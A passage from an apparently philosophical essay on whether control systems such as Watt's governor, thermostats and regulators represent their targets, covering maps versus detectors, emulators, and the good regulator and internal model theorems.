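In 2010 the philosopher Karsten Nielsen proposed a more precise answer to the argument about lag. As *Representation 1*, a set of lecture slides on the debate, explains, he solved the governor's equation for the engine speed. We can move the gravity and friction terms to the other side, divide by $\sin\theta\cos\theta$, take the square root and divide by $n$:

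$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\theta'' + \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta + r\theta'}{\sin\theta\cos\theta}}$$

The angle alone gives the wrong speed while the arms are moving, but the angle and its first two rates of change together carry enough information to give the right one. In the example where the spindle jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are at 38.3 degrees in the first instant. They are not yet moving, so $\theta'$ is zero, but they are already accelerating, and $\theta''$ is 5.35. The top of the fraction is then 5.35 + 12.16 = 17.51 and the bottom is 0.486. The ratio is 36, and its square root is 6, the spindle's new speed.

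The slides conclude that representations may be harder to find than we first thought. But nothing in the governor seems to use the combination that Nielsen found. In the standard model, the steam supply depends on the height of the sleeve, and therefore on $\cos\theta$. The valve is in the same position whether the arms are at rest at 50 degrees or rising quickly through 50 degrees, although the engine speeds are different. Nielsen's formula is rather like a probe that recovers a property by combining several activations when the later layers respond to only one of those activations.

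The formula also depends on which quantities we hold fixed. If we know the engine speed, we can solve the same equation for $g$ and calculate the strength of gravity from the movement of the arms. On Earth, gravity hardly varies and engine speed does, which is a good reason to solve for speed. But this reason comes from the governor's job and surroundings rather than from the algebra.

### Whether the representational story adds anything

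Even if the angle meets every condition for representing speed, we can still ask why that matters. In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000), Chemero tried to repair arguments against representation that he thought lacked detail. He objects to Bechtel that the equation already predicts how the arms will move, and that together with an equation for the engine it predicts everything the system does. Adding that the angle represents the speed yields no new predictions, so defenders of representation have to explain what the addition is for.

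Nielsen agrees that this needs an answer. A loose remark that the angle stands for the speed could hardly improve on a precise equation, so he thinks a representational account must be comparably detailed to add anything. His solved equation is meant to provide that detail. But he gets it by rearranging the terms of the dynamical equation, so the two accounts can't really be rivals. Nielsen accepts this and suggests speaking of a dynamical account of the governor's representational structure.

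This reconciles the two accounts but doesn't quite meet Chemero's challenge, because rearranging an equation doesn't change what we can predict from it. Bechtel's point about design does more to meet the challenge. The equation would also hold for a pair of arms spinning on a workbench with no valve attached, so it doesn't explain why Watt put them between the flywheel and the valve. He put them there because the valve needs to vary with the speed, and the arms make this possible. Chemero could reply that "sensor" would do as well as "representation" here, since we can explain why a part is there without attributing content to it.

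A richer description of the governor is also weak evidence that it represents engine speed. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that explains perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors. If we can describe three moving metal parts as a system that predicts, we need more than a similar description to conclude that a brain or a network contains predictions.

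### What the loop does over longer times

The equation for the arms covers only half of the system. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that philosophers have concentrated on it and neglected what determines the speed of the engine. If $P_1$ is the turning force from the steam, $P$ is the opposing force from the workload and $I$ is the rotational inertia, then

$$I\omega' = P_1 - P$$

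The engine speeds up when the steam supplies more force than the looms require, slows down when it supplies less, and runs at a steady speed only when the two are equal.

Weinberger points out that the governor can't keep the engine's speed constant when the workload changes, though almost everyone says it does. A heavier load needs more steam, the valve lets in more steam only if the arms are lower, and the arms are lower only if the spindle is slower. Suppose a valve supplies 10 units of force with the arms at 57 degrees, 12 at 50 degrees and 15 at 38 degrees. The spindle then settles at 6 radians per second under a load of 10 units, 5.5 under a load of 12 and 5 under a load of 15. The differences are smaller in a real governor, since the speed varies only with the inverse square root of a quantity that rises with the load. Weinberger concludes that the governor's more important function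 is to match the steam supply to the workload.

He draws two causal diagrams of the system, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first would change the second. The short-term diagram shows a loop. Speed affects the angle, the angle affects the steam, and the steam and the workload together affect how the speed changes, which determines the speed a moment later. The long-term diagram covers only the values at which the system settles. In it, the workload determines the steam supply, which determines both the angle and the speed. Each diagram is correct for its own timescale.

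The short-term diagram weakens van Gelder's argument from mutual determination. Angle and speed affect each other, but by different routes and with a delay, so we can ask how the angle depends on the speed at a given moment. Weinberger treats the arms' response time as negligible for most purposes, which also weakens the argument about lag. Suppose $r$ is 10 per second and the spindle slows evenly from 6 to 5.5 radians per second over half a minute. The arms are then never more than about 0.6 seconds behind, and anyone who read the speed from their angle would be wrong by about 0.01 radians per second.

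However, the long-term diagram raises the question of whether the angle represents speed or workload. With the invented valve, a settled angle of 50 degrees corresponds to both a speed of 5.5 and a load of 12 units. If the governor's function is to match steam to workload, the angle may represent workload. But suppose the fire burns hotter and the steam pressure rises while the load stays at 12. The engine speeds up, the arms rise, and the valve closes a little. When everything settles, the angle is wider than 50 degrees. It still matches the speed, because the equation for the arms contains the speed and not the load, but it no longer corresponds to a load of 12. The angle therefore matches speed in a wider range of conditions, which makes speed the better candidate for what it represents.

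### "The speed is high" or "close the valve"

So far the candidates for the content have all been descriptions, such as "the speed is 5.5", which are accurate if the world matches them. Content can also be directive. A directive such as "close the valve a little" can be carried out or not, but it isn't true or false. The arm angle could have either kind of content, since it looks like a description when treated as an effect of the speed and like an instruction when treated as the cause of the valve's position.

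The two kinds of content imply different errors. If a rusty hinge holds the arms too low, their angle misdescribes the engine's speed, and the valve moves to the position the angle prescribes, which is wrong for the actual speed. If the linkage slips, the angle describes the speed accurately, but the valve does not move to the prescribed position.

Millikan argued in 1995 that the simplest representations are both descriptive and directive. She named them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call describes where the food is and directs the chicks to come and eat it. The chicks can respond without first combining a belief about the food with a desire to eat. Millikan considers purely descriptive representations more sophisticated, because an animal must combine them with a goal before it can use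 them. The governor's arm angle fits the simpler pattern well. It corresponds to a certain engine speed and produces a certain valve opening, with no other state in between. Weinberger similarly describes the angle as both sensor and actuator, whereas van Gelder's computational governor would use separate parts for sensing and actuation.

The directive can't be "bring the speed to 6", however. The governor has no part that corresponds to a desired speed. Its owner may want 6, but with the heavier load it will settle at 5.5 and stay there. Weinberger contrasts it with a car's cruise control, which adds up the past differences between the actual speed $\omega$ and a target $\omega_r$:

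$$P_1 = k(\omega_r - \omega) + k_i\int_0^t(\omega_r - \omega(\tau))\,d\tau$$

The constants $k$ and $k_i$ determine how strongly the controller responds to the present difference and to the accumulated total. When the car slows down on a hill, the total grows, which opens the throttle further until the car returns to the target speed. A controller of this type has to keep track of its target somehow, and Weinberger argues that it has a setpoint in a sense that the governor does not. It is also a better candidate than the governor for directive content about a goal, because one can change its target without changing how it measures speed.

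Pushmi-pullyu content is a good description of what the angle would represent, but it doesn't show that the angle represents anything. We could equally well give the brake cable the content "the rider is squeezing, so press the pads". We still need a reason to attribute content to the arms and not to the cable.

### Guiding action and processing information

According to Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg's guidance theory, a state represents something for a subject if the subject uses the state to guide its actions with respect to that thing. The state doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents, so the theory also covers plans and mistaken beliefs. In the governor, the angle guides the valve, and the valve's movements affect the engine's speed, which seems to support Bechtel. On a strict reading, though, the governor doesn't qualify, because Anderson and Rosenberg explain guidance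 in terms of choices among possible actions, and the linkage leaves the valve only one position for each angle. It is also hard to say who or what the subject would be.

Gualtiero Piccinini holds that feedback control need not involve information processing. He says a process computes if it follows a rule that depends on differences between states and not on what the states are made of. Cruise control fits this description, because the same calculation could run on voltages, pulses or beads. Watt's governor depends on its physical properties, since the balls have to be heavy enough to move the valve. The arms push the linkage, which pushes the valve, much as a brake cable pulls a brake. If this is enough to explain how the speed stays within its range, we don't need to say that the governor processes information about speed.

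A small change to the design makes this view much less clear. On large engines, engineers let the arms move only a light pilot valve, which admits oil to a cylinder that moves the heavy steam valve. The arms now contribute almost no force, and any other signal that varied with speed in the same way could replace them. This looks much more like information processing, although the arms respond to the engine exactly as before. Either the angle of the arms began to represent speed when engineers added the pilot valve and cylinder, or the difference between exerting force and carrying information is a matter of degree.

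### The argument in steps

The case for representation comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. *While the engine is working, the arm angle corresponds to its speed.* Van Gelder rejects this, because the match is exact only at equilibrium. Bechtel accepts an imperfect match, and Nielsen replaces the angle with the angle and its first two rates of change.
2. *The valve responds to the angle, and the governor does its job because the angle corresponds to the speed.* Bechtel accepts this. Nielsen's repair of the first premise puts it in doubt, because the valve doesn't respond to the rates of change.
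3. *A state can stand in for something that it also helps to change.* Van Gelder rejects this and Bechtel defends it. Weinberger's short-term diagram supports Bechtel by separating the effect of speed on angle from the effect of angle on speed.
4. *If a state corresponds to something and does its job because of that correspondence, it represents that thing.* Bechtel accepts this. Ramsey rejects it because of cases like the firing pin, and Piccinini's view gives a further reason to reject it where a mechanism works by force alone.
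5. *Therefore, the arm angle represents the engine's speed.* Chemero can grant all four premises and still deny that this conclusion explains anything that the equations leave out.

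## Telling a map from a detector

If the governor's arm angle represents engine speed at all, it does so as a detector rather than a map. Several philosophers doubt that detectors and maps are different. A detector with several graded states has a structural correspondence with what it detects, and it guides action. If a structural representation needs only a homomorphism that the system uses, every thermostat contains one. That would be awkward for structural theories, because many of their defenders wanted a standard that simple detectors fail.

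### The bimetallic strip

Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals joined face to face. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends. If the layers are equally thick and equally stiff, the curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{3(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)(T-T_0)}{2h}$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the fractions by which the two metals expand per degree, $h$ is the thickness of the whole strip, $T$ is the temperature and $T_0$ is the temperature at which the strip is straight. Take a strip of brass and Invar (an alloy that hardly expands) that is 10 cm long and half a millimetre thick, with one end fixed. Its free end moves about 0.27 mm per degree. If the strip is straight at 15 °C, the end has moved 0.8 mm at 18 °C, 1.35 mm at 20 °C and 1.9 mm at 22 °C. A contact that opens at 1.35 mm therefore switches the furnace off at 20 °C.

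The relation "more bent than" among the strip's states corresponds exactly to "hotter than" among the temperatures. Equal steps in temperature also produce equal steps in curvature, whereas the governor's arms don't respond this evenly to speed. The thermostat works by bending, so we don't have to invent the relation afterwards, as in Newman's proof. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, uses the strip to argue that every detector has a correspondence of this kind. The hair in a hygrometer gets longer as the air gets damper, and the float in a fuel tank sinks as the tank empties.

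### Three versions of the argument

Ramsey contrasts maps with receptors, his term for states that a system uses because they respond reliably to some condition. Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that there is no such contrast. Measuring anything requires a homomorphism from the thing measured to the instrument, so every receptor that could serve as an instrument has one. This includes receptors with only two states, just as a car's oil light is a measuring instrument even though it makes fewer distinctions than the fuel gauge.

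Morgan then compares Gallistel's functioning homomorphism with Dretske's account of receptors. Both require a state that depends causally on something in the world and guides behaviour towards it. Gallistel also requires a homomorphism, but any reliable dependence already supplies one. The two accounts also agree that circadian clocks, the biochemical cycles of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun, are representations, and that the clock of a Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years is not. The cavefish's clock has a 47-hour cycle and still regulates its metabolism, but it doesn't respond to anything in the environment that it helps the fish deal with.

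Morgan concludes that receptors are structural representations. He accepts both as representations but denies that either notion explains what is distinctive about minds, since the circadian clocks of plants also qualify.

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) hold that maps and detectors differ only in degree. On this view, a fuel gauge is more like a map than an oil light is, but there is no sharp line between detection and structural representation. Morgan accepts that some correspondences are richer than others, but he thinks richness affects how much a state can represent rather than whether it represents.

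Facchin draws a more hostile conclusion. He agrees with Ramsey that detectors such as the strip merely pass on a cause, like a gun's firing pin, and so are not representations. If some detectors meet every condition for being a structural representation, those conditions can't be enough for representation either. He tests the most demanding definition he knows, from Paweł Gładziejewski, which has four conditions:

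- the vehicle is structurally similar to the target;
- the system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards the target;
- the vehicle can be decoupled from the target;
- the system can detect the vehicle's errors.

A paper map meets all four conditions. Its layout matches the city's, travellers use it to choose routes, they can do so from another country, and they can find out if it is wrong. Facchin argues that some detectors also meet all four.

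### Whether the strip's order does any work

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that a detector works by being in the right state at the right time, while a map works through the relations among its parts. Suppose we scramble the strip so that its end moves 1.9 mm at 18 °C, 0.8 mm at 20 °C and 1.35 mm at 22 °C, and rewire the thermostat so that each position still has the effect that suits its temperature. The strip's movements no longer follow the order of the temperatures, but the furnace still switches on and off correctly. But if we scramble the distances on a map, travellers will choose bad routes even if every dot still stands for the right town.

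The rewiring makes this reply less decisive. In the original thermostat, one contact is enough because the strip reaches 1.35 mm at 20 °C and stays past it at every higher temperature, so the design does rely on the order. One could answer that a list with one entry per temperature can replace the order, whereas a list of distances between ten towns needs 45 entries, but that seems much like the difference in degree that Nirshberg and Shapiro accept.

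Facchin instead looks for a relation that every detector needs, and proposes order in time. If the room goes from 18 °C to 20 °C to 22 °C, the strip must go through the corresponding states in the same order, or the thermostat will malfunction. An anonymous reviewer objected that litmus paper taken out of a solution keeps its colour while someone dilutes the solution. Facchin answers that the paper is then indicating wrongly, and that dipping it again restores the match.

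This argument doesn't show that the thermostat uses temporal relations. Changing the order of the strip's states relative to the temperatures also puts the strip in the wrong state at some temperature, and that alone explains the malfunction. Nothing in the thermostat compares an earlier state with a later one, so the temporal order fails Shea's test of sensitivity.

Artiga thinks the two sides are mostly arguing about different kinds of use. The critics are right if a system only has to use single states, but many detectors fail to qualify if it must use the relations between states. His example is a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and an injection raises this to 100 times without any rewiring and without making the cell less reliable. The cricket escapes from bats just as often, so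 its success doesn't depend on the ratio between the two rates.

The same test can exclude things that look much more like maps. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. One explanation is that this arrangement keeps the connections between cells short and so saves energy. If that is its only benefit, the animal would see just as well if we moved the cells around but kept their connections.

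But requiring the use of relations still allows some very simple mechanisms to count. Bees learn to associate a colour with nectar, and the strength of the link between their internal states for colour and nectar should match a real connection between the two. Artiga imagines a child who paints the garden flowers pink. Bees that learn to link pink with nectar do worse when the paint disappears than bees that learned to link yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers. The relation therefore matters to their success, though the mechanism may be no more than two connected detectors. Shea's further requirement, that some component respond to the relation between the internal states, probably excludes this mechanism, because nothing else in the bee has to respond to the link's strength.

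### Decoupling

Gładziejewski distinguishes weak decoupling, which requires that no causal chain run from the target to both the vehicle and the part of the system that uses it, from strong decoupling, which requires that the whole system have no causal contact with the target. Someone who plans a trip with a map of a distant city meets the strong version. The thermostat and the governor fail even the weak one. If we seal the thermostat's strip off from the air in the room, it stops tracking the temperature there.

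Facchin's examples include DidaBots, simple robots that push cubes into clusters. Their sensors face sideways, so a robot that meets a cube head-on pushes it without sensing it. When a side sensor detects another cube, the robot turns away and leaves the first one there. Facchin counts the sensors as weakly decoupled from the cube while the robot pushes it. This is not very convincing, because the sensors are merely inactive, and their inactivity doesn't seem to stand for the cube.

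His imaginary smoke detector is a better counterexample. It hangs on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce a heavy toxic smoke that stays near the floor, where the detector can't sense it. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge, between the detector's switch and the alarm. The longer a fire burns, the more charge the capacitor stores and the more heavy smoke builds up. After the fire goes out, the capacitor slowly discharges and keeps the alarm ringing while the ventilation clears the smoke. Its charge matches the amount of heavy smoke because both depend on the fire. The capacitor is strongly decoupled from the smoke and guides a suitable response to it, but it works just like a battery.

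### Offline use and the emulator

The toy car's card works without any sensing of the bends ahead, but only while the car is moving. Offline planning requires the system to run through the states of the representational vehicle when it is not acting on the target, and to let the result affect what it does later.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some tasks are "representation-hungry", meaning that they are especially hard to explain without representations. Some of these tasks involve reasoning about things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible. Clark later gave the example of counting the windows of your New York apartment while on holiday in Rome. You can't see the windows as you count them, so something inside you apparently has to stand in for them.

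Rick Grush's emulator is a mechanism that could do this. It is an internal model of the system being controlled. It receives a copy of each command and predicts the feedback the command will produce. Signals from a moving arm take time to reach the brain, so predicting them lets the brain correct the movement sooner. If the brain holds back the commands to the muscles, the same process can produce an imagined movement. Morgan points out that "emulator" is in effect Grush's name for a forward model, a standard idea in the neuroscience of movement.

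A heating controller could contain a very simple emulator. Let $r$ be its stored estimate of the room's temperature, and let $a$ be 1 if the furnace is on and 0 if it is off. If it is 5 °C outside, the controller might update the estimate for each ten minutes by

$$r_{\text{next}} = r + 1.5a - 0.05(r-5)$$

The numbers are invented. Starting from 14 °C with the furnace on, the formula gives 15.1, 16.0, 17.0, 17.9, 18.8, 19.6 and 20.3 °C. The controller can compute these values before lighting the furnace and find that reaching 20 °C will take about 70 minutes. The plan will succeed only if the room actually warms this way, so the formula is an example of the dynamic homomorphism that the network itself carries out. The bimetallic strip can't plan ahead like this, because its curvature follows only the present temperature.

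Morgan's counterexample is the plant *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves turn overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and continue to do so for several days without sunlight. Its circadian clock therefore guides its behaviour towards an absent sun, though nobody would say that the plant remembers or imagines anything. Neurons in the early visual cortex, which normally count as detectors, also seem to become active offline when people visualise things.

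But the plant's clock goes through a single cycle, and the plant never runs two alternatives and chooses between them. If planning requires such a choice, the plant does not plan. The heating controller can meet this requirement, and so can the rat, if it really does choose routes by comparing sequences of place cell activity. The controller has no more of a mind than the plant, which supports Morgan's claim that structural representations are not distinctively mental, but we can still distinguish the controller from a detector.

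Artiga worries instead that if offline use is what makes the rat's map such a clear case of representation, the structural correspondence may contribute little, since detectors have correspondences too. He treats this inference as fallible and grants that offline reasoning probably needs a correspondence. The heating controller suggests that offline use and correspondence work together. Running the formula in advance is useful only because the formula matches the room, and if the controller never ran it in advance, the match would do little more than a thermometer does.

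### Detecting its own errors

The condition on error requires the system to respond when its vehicle is inaccurate, not just to correct the target. A thermostat corrects the temperature of the room, but if someone bends the strip, it will keep the room at the wrong temperature indefinitely without registering a fault. The governor and the toy car fail the condition in the same way.

Facchin's main counterexample is a real robot that Simon Bovet built. It has a separate network for each sense and for its motors. In each network, one group of units registers the current input, another takes on the state predicted from activity in the rest of the system, and a third registers the difference. For example, when the robot moves forward, the visual network predicts that the scene will expand. The differences drive the motors. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze by turning towards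 the side on which it had been touched. At the start of each trial it had no contact with the reward, so Facchin concludes that its simple detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions.

One could reply that these units are more than detectors. Those in the third group respond to a relation between two other states, which the strip does not do. A system of detectors may also be more than a detector. For example, place cells each respond to one location but together form a map.

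Facchin anticipates this reply and modifies the smoke detector. He adds a timer that starts when the detector registers smoke, and a bimetallic strip that stops the timer if the strip gets hot. If the timer runs out before then, there was probably no fire, and the device silences the alarm. The system can now correct the capacitor's errors, but the capacitor works as it did before. It is hard to see why a timer elsewhere in the circuit should turn the capacitor into a representation.

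This is a good argument against making error detection the deciding condition. It is less effective against structural theories as a whole, because the capacitor fails Gładziejewski's second condition on the stricter reading of "exploits". The alarm depends only on the charge at each moment, and nothing responds to relations among different amounts of charge.

It is also hard to say what counts as detecting an error. A traveller with an accurate map of the wrong city will get lost, and so will one with a bad map of the right city, so noticing that an action has failed does not show that the representation was wrong. Facchin points out that Gładziejewski himself says we cannot always tell these cases apart.

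### Relations among many parts

The remaining condition is that the vehicle has many parts and some component responds to the relations among them. Changing those relations should change what the system does, even if each part still corresponds to the right thing. This excludes the strip, which is in only one state at a time. Making the strip more sensitive would give it more states but no more parts. The condition also excludes the layout of the visual cortex if its only benefit is shorter connections.

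A relation between two parts can be useful. On one hypothesis about vision, when the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony, the brain treats the two properties as belonging to the same object. Other cells would respond to the timing, so the mechanism would meet Shea's requirement. But the relation always has the same content, that the two properties go together, which is much less than a map provides.

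Having more parts doesn't guarantee a map either. Some insects that have found food store something like a snapshot of the surrounding landmarks. Later they compare it with what they see and move in the direction that reduces the difference. The snapshot may have many parts, and models of the process subtract and average them in various ways. Artiga accepts this as a rich structural representation. Still, it guides the insect much as a target temperature guides a heating system, by giving it a difference to reduce. The insect could not use the snapshot alone to compare two routes.

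Artiga concludes that something can easily meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, so a definition requiring all of them might pick out an arbitrary bundle of features. The emulator and the cognitive map do meet several of them together, though some of their entries below depend on how the system is built or on hypotheses that the recordings don't settle.

| System | Decoupled from its target | Offline use in planning | Detects its own errors | Uses relations among many parts |
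|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Emulator | Yes, when it runs ahead of feedback | Yes, if it tries out commands before acting | Only if it compares predictions with feedback | Possibly for an arm; no for the one-number room model |
| Rat's cognitive map | Yes, while the rat rests | Yes, if the sequences guide its choice of route | The recordings don't show this | Yes, if the rat compares sequences |

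## Whether every good controller must contain a model

A bimetallic strip and a heating controller with a formula for the room can both keep a room near 20 °C, but only the controller has anything like a model of the room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a paper in cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that successful regulation requires a model, and that a brain must therefore model its environment to keep its owner alive. The proof of their well-known theorem establishes much less than the title states, though some later theorems come closer. If the claim were right, the dispute over the governor would be easy to settle, since anything that controls well, including the strip, would have to contain a model. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists works in psychology,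 neuroscience and robotics that cite the theorem as proof of such claims.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns three variables. $S$ is what happens in the system being regulated, which we can think of as a disturbance, such as the weather. $R$ is the regulator's action. $Z$ is the outcome, and the other two determine it completely: $z = \psi(r,s)$. Each disturbance has a fixed probability, and a regulator amounts to a set of probabilities $p(r \mid s)$, which specify how often it takes action $r$ when the disturbance is $s$. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

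$$H(Z) = \sum_z p(z)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(z)}$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

Suppose a room has a heater that is either on or off, and four kinds of weather are equally common. Each entry is the room's temperature.

| Weather | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | right | too cold |
| Rain | right | too cold |
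| Cloud | too hot | right |
| Sun | too hot | right |

A regulator that tosses a coin each day gets the right temperature half the time and each of the two other temperatures a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the temperature is 1.5 bits. Leaving the heater on all year gives 1 bit. The best regulator turns it on for frost and rain and off for cloud and sun, so the temperature is always right and the entropy is zero.

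The proof has four steps:

1. Take any regulator with the lowest possible entropy. Suppose that for one disturbance it sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes an action that leads to a different outcome, $z_2$.
2. Shift a little probability from one of these actions to the other, in whichever direction makes $p(z_1)$ and $p(z_2)$ more unequal. This always lowers the entropy.
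3. The entropy was already as low as possible, so the supposition was false. For each disturbance, all the actions that the regulator ever takes must lead to the same outcome.
4. Where several actions lead to the same outcome, keep one and drop the rest. The outcomes don't change, and the regulator now has exactly one action for each disturbance.

For example, a regulator that turns the heater on for one in five cloudy days makes the room too hot 5 per cent of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.29 bits. If the room were the right temperature on those days too, the entropy would be zero.

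The result is a function $h: S \to R$ that gives an action for each disturbance. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because $h$ maps the system's events to the regulator's actions. But only the fourth step produces this function, and it does so by replacing the original regulator with a simpler one. They acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful, but call them "unnecessarily complex". So even by their definition of a model, the theorem doesn't show that every good regulator is one.

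### A heater that stays on

Now suppose the heater is in a cellar that it is too weak to overheat.

| Weather | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | right | too cold |
| Rain | right | too cold |
| Cloud | right | right |
| Sun | right | right |

Here a switch jammed in the "on" position is a perfect regulator. Its function $h$ sends all four kinds of weather to the same action, so its action gives no information about the weather. It satisfies the theorem just as the dead unit on the road satisfied the bare definition of a homomorphism. A regulator that tosses a coin on sunny days also keeps the entropy of the outcome at zero, but its actions are not a function of the weather.

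Thobani makes the same point with a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The golfer can hold the putter at 63 degrees for every shot. The angle is then a constant function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model that location. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A heater so powerful that the room is too hot in any weather would achieve zero entropy too. Thobani mentions a possible defence, that keeping the outcome within a narrow range is the hard part and the choice of range is secondary.

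Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that two bloggers had already identified the gap between the original paper's title and its proof. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he had got stuck on the original paper because it uses basic notation in non-standard ways and doesn't state its hypotheses clearly, so he proved his own guess at its core idea. In 2021 John Wentworth (johnswentworth in the dialogue about horses and night cows) objected to the proof's notion of a model. The proof lets the regulator observe $S$ fully when choosing its action, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model of that input, even though it inferred nothing.

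Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that sense the disturbance directly because those that wait for an error, such as the governor, can never bring the entropy to zero. They considered such error-driven regulators primitive. A cow has both kinds. When ice-cold air blows past, nerves in its skin register the cold, and its body produces more heat before the blood can cool. A centre in its brain also reacts once the blood has cooled, but only as a reserve.

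### What a memory has to keep

Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator sees only some data $X$, such as a barometer reading, rather than the disturbance itself. It tries to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcome. If two readings imply the same probabilities for tomorrow's weather, the same actions are best after both, so a regulator with no needless variation will act the same way. It behaves as if it worked out the probabilities from the reading and used only those to choose an action, though it could be following a printed list of readings and actions.

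Wentworth adds a delay to get a model inside the regulator. In the evening the regulator receives $X$, stores something, $M$, and then loses $X$. In the morning it receives further data $Y$, which determine its task, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Suppose that one evening's reading implies a 60 per cent chance of frost and another's implies 90 per cent. If the only possible task is to guess whether there will be frost, $M$ can be the same after both readings. But if the task might be to decide whether to drain the pipes, which is worthwhile only if frost is more than 75 per cent likely, $M$ must be different.

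The modified theorem requires a range of tasks rich enough that, whenever two readings imply different probabilities, at least one possible task has different best actions. It also requires the regulator to be optimal and $M$ to contain no more information than necessary. Then for any two readings $x$ and $x'$,

$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

If two readings leave the regulator with the same memory, it acts the same way on every task, so the probabilities can't differ. When the probabilities are the same, no task requires the regulator to distinguish the readings, so a memory with nothing superfluous will be the same for both.

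This is a big improvement on the original theorem, because the evening's data can influence the morning's action only through $M$. The memory therefore carries the information and the regulator uses it. But the theorem doesn't restrict how $M$ encodes the probabilities, beyond matching memories to probabilities one to one. $M$ could store 60 per cent as the number 17 and 90 per cent as the number 4. A structural theory would also require the memories to preserve some order or distance, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Trained networks are also unlikely to be exactly optimal or to store the minimum, so the theorem applies to them only as an idealisation.

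### A controller that remembers the hill

Control engineers have a different theorem, the internal model principle, which applies to the regulators that Conant and Ashby thought primitive. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published it in 1976 for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of later results with the same central claim. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them, and can use it to generate signals that cancel the disturbances.

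The cruise control described earlier is a simple example. Suppose a car reaches a hill that would slow it by $d$ km/h, and the controller has opened the throttle enough to add $u$ km/h. The car is then $e = d - u$ too slow. Once a second, the controller adds half of this error to $u$:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.5\,e_t$$

If $d$ is 8 and $u$ starts at zero, the error goes from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and $u$ approaches 8. This is an integral controller because $u$ is a running total. Without a running total, some error remains, as with the governor, because the extra throttle lasts only while there is an error. For example, if $u$ is always three times the present error, the car settles where $e = 8 - 3e$, which is 2 km/h too slow.

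Once the error reaches zero, the integral controller receives no further information about the hill, but it still has to supply 8 km/h of extra speed. It can do this because its rule has become $u_{t+1} = u_t$, and a hill with a constant slope follows the same rule, $d_{t+1} = d_t$. This match is a dynamic homomorphism that the controller itself carries out. If the hill gets steadily steeper and its slowing effect grows by 1 km/h each second, a controller with one running total leaves the car 2 km/h too slow. A second running total, which stores how fast the disturbance is growing, removes this error. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

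Wonham later extended the principle beyond linear systems. Thobani sets out the four assumptions of this version:

- once everything has settled, the states of the controller and of what it controls are a function of the state of the outside source of disturbances;
- when regulation is perfect, the controller's states over time are enough to work out the initial state of that source;
- the system ends up in a set of good states and stays there;
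- while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

It follows that different states of the source correspond to different states of the controller. This excludes the jammed switch, which has only one state. According to *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on LessWrong, Wonham and his colleagues think that controllers that do their job naturally satisfy these assumptions, and that the assumptions aren't there just to make the proof work. But the fourth assumption excludes some good controllers. For example, a car with a sensor for the slope of the road could set its throttle directly, without needing any memory.

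Thobani thinks that even the stronger criteria are too easy to meet, citing a bicycle's suspension spring as an example. The outside source is the ground under the front wheel, and regulation is perfect whenever the ground is level. Each height of the ground corresponds to a different length of the spring, and while the ground stays level, the spring's length stays the same. The spring therefore counts as containing an internal model of the ground, which seems absurd. Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the target, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

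The spring keeps its length only because the ground is pressing on it, and it will extend if someone lifts the bicycle. The running total, by contrast, is decoupled from the hill, since $u$ will stay at 8 if the cruise control's error signal is stuck at zero. But it is a very thin model, because the same 8 km/h could come from a headwind or a heavy trailer, and nothing in the controller represents where the hill ends.

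### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Many robots and simple organisms perform tasks with no obvious model, which is awkward for Conant and Ashby's claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo and colleagues accept such cases and change the definition of "model". Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model if its states follow the system's states through some mapping. Under the new definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about the environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model in this sense.

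The setting is deterministic and runs in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent's state $x$ determines an action $a(x)$. The action and the environment's state $y$ determine the environment's next state $y'$ and a sensor reading $o$. The agent's next state $x'$ depends on $x$ and $o$. The observer chooses a good set $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$ that count as success. A regulating set $K$ is a nonempty subset of $G$ in which every pair leads to a pair in $K$. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

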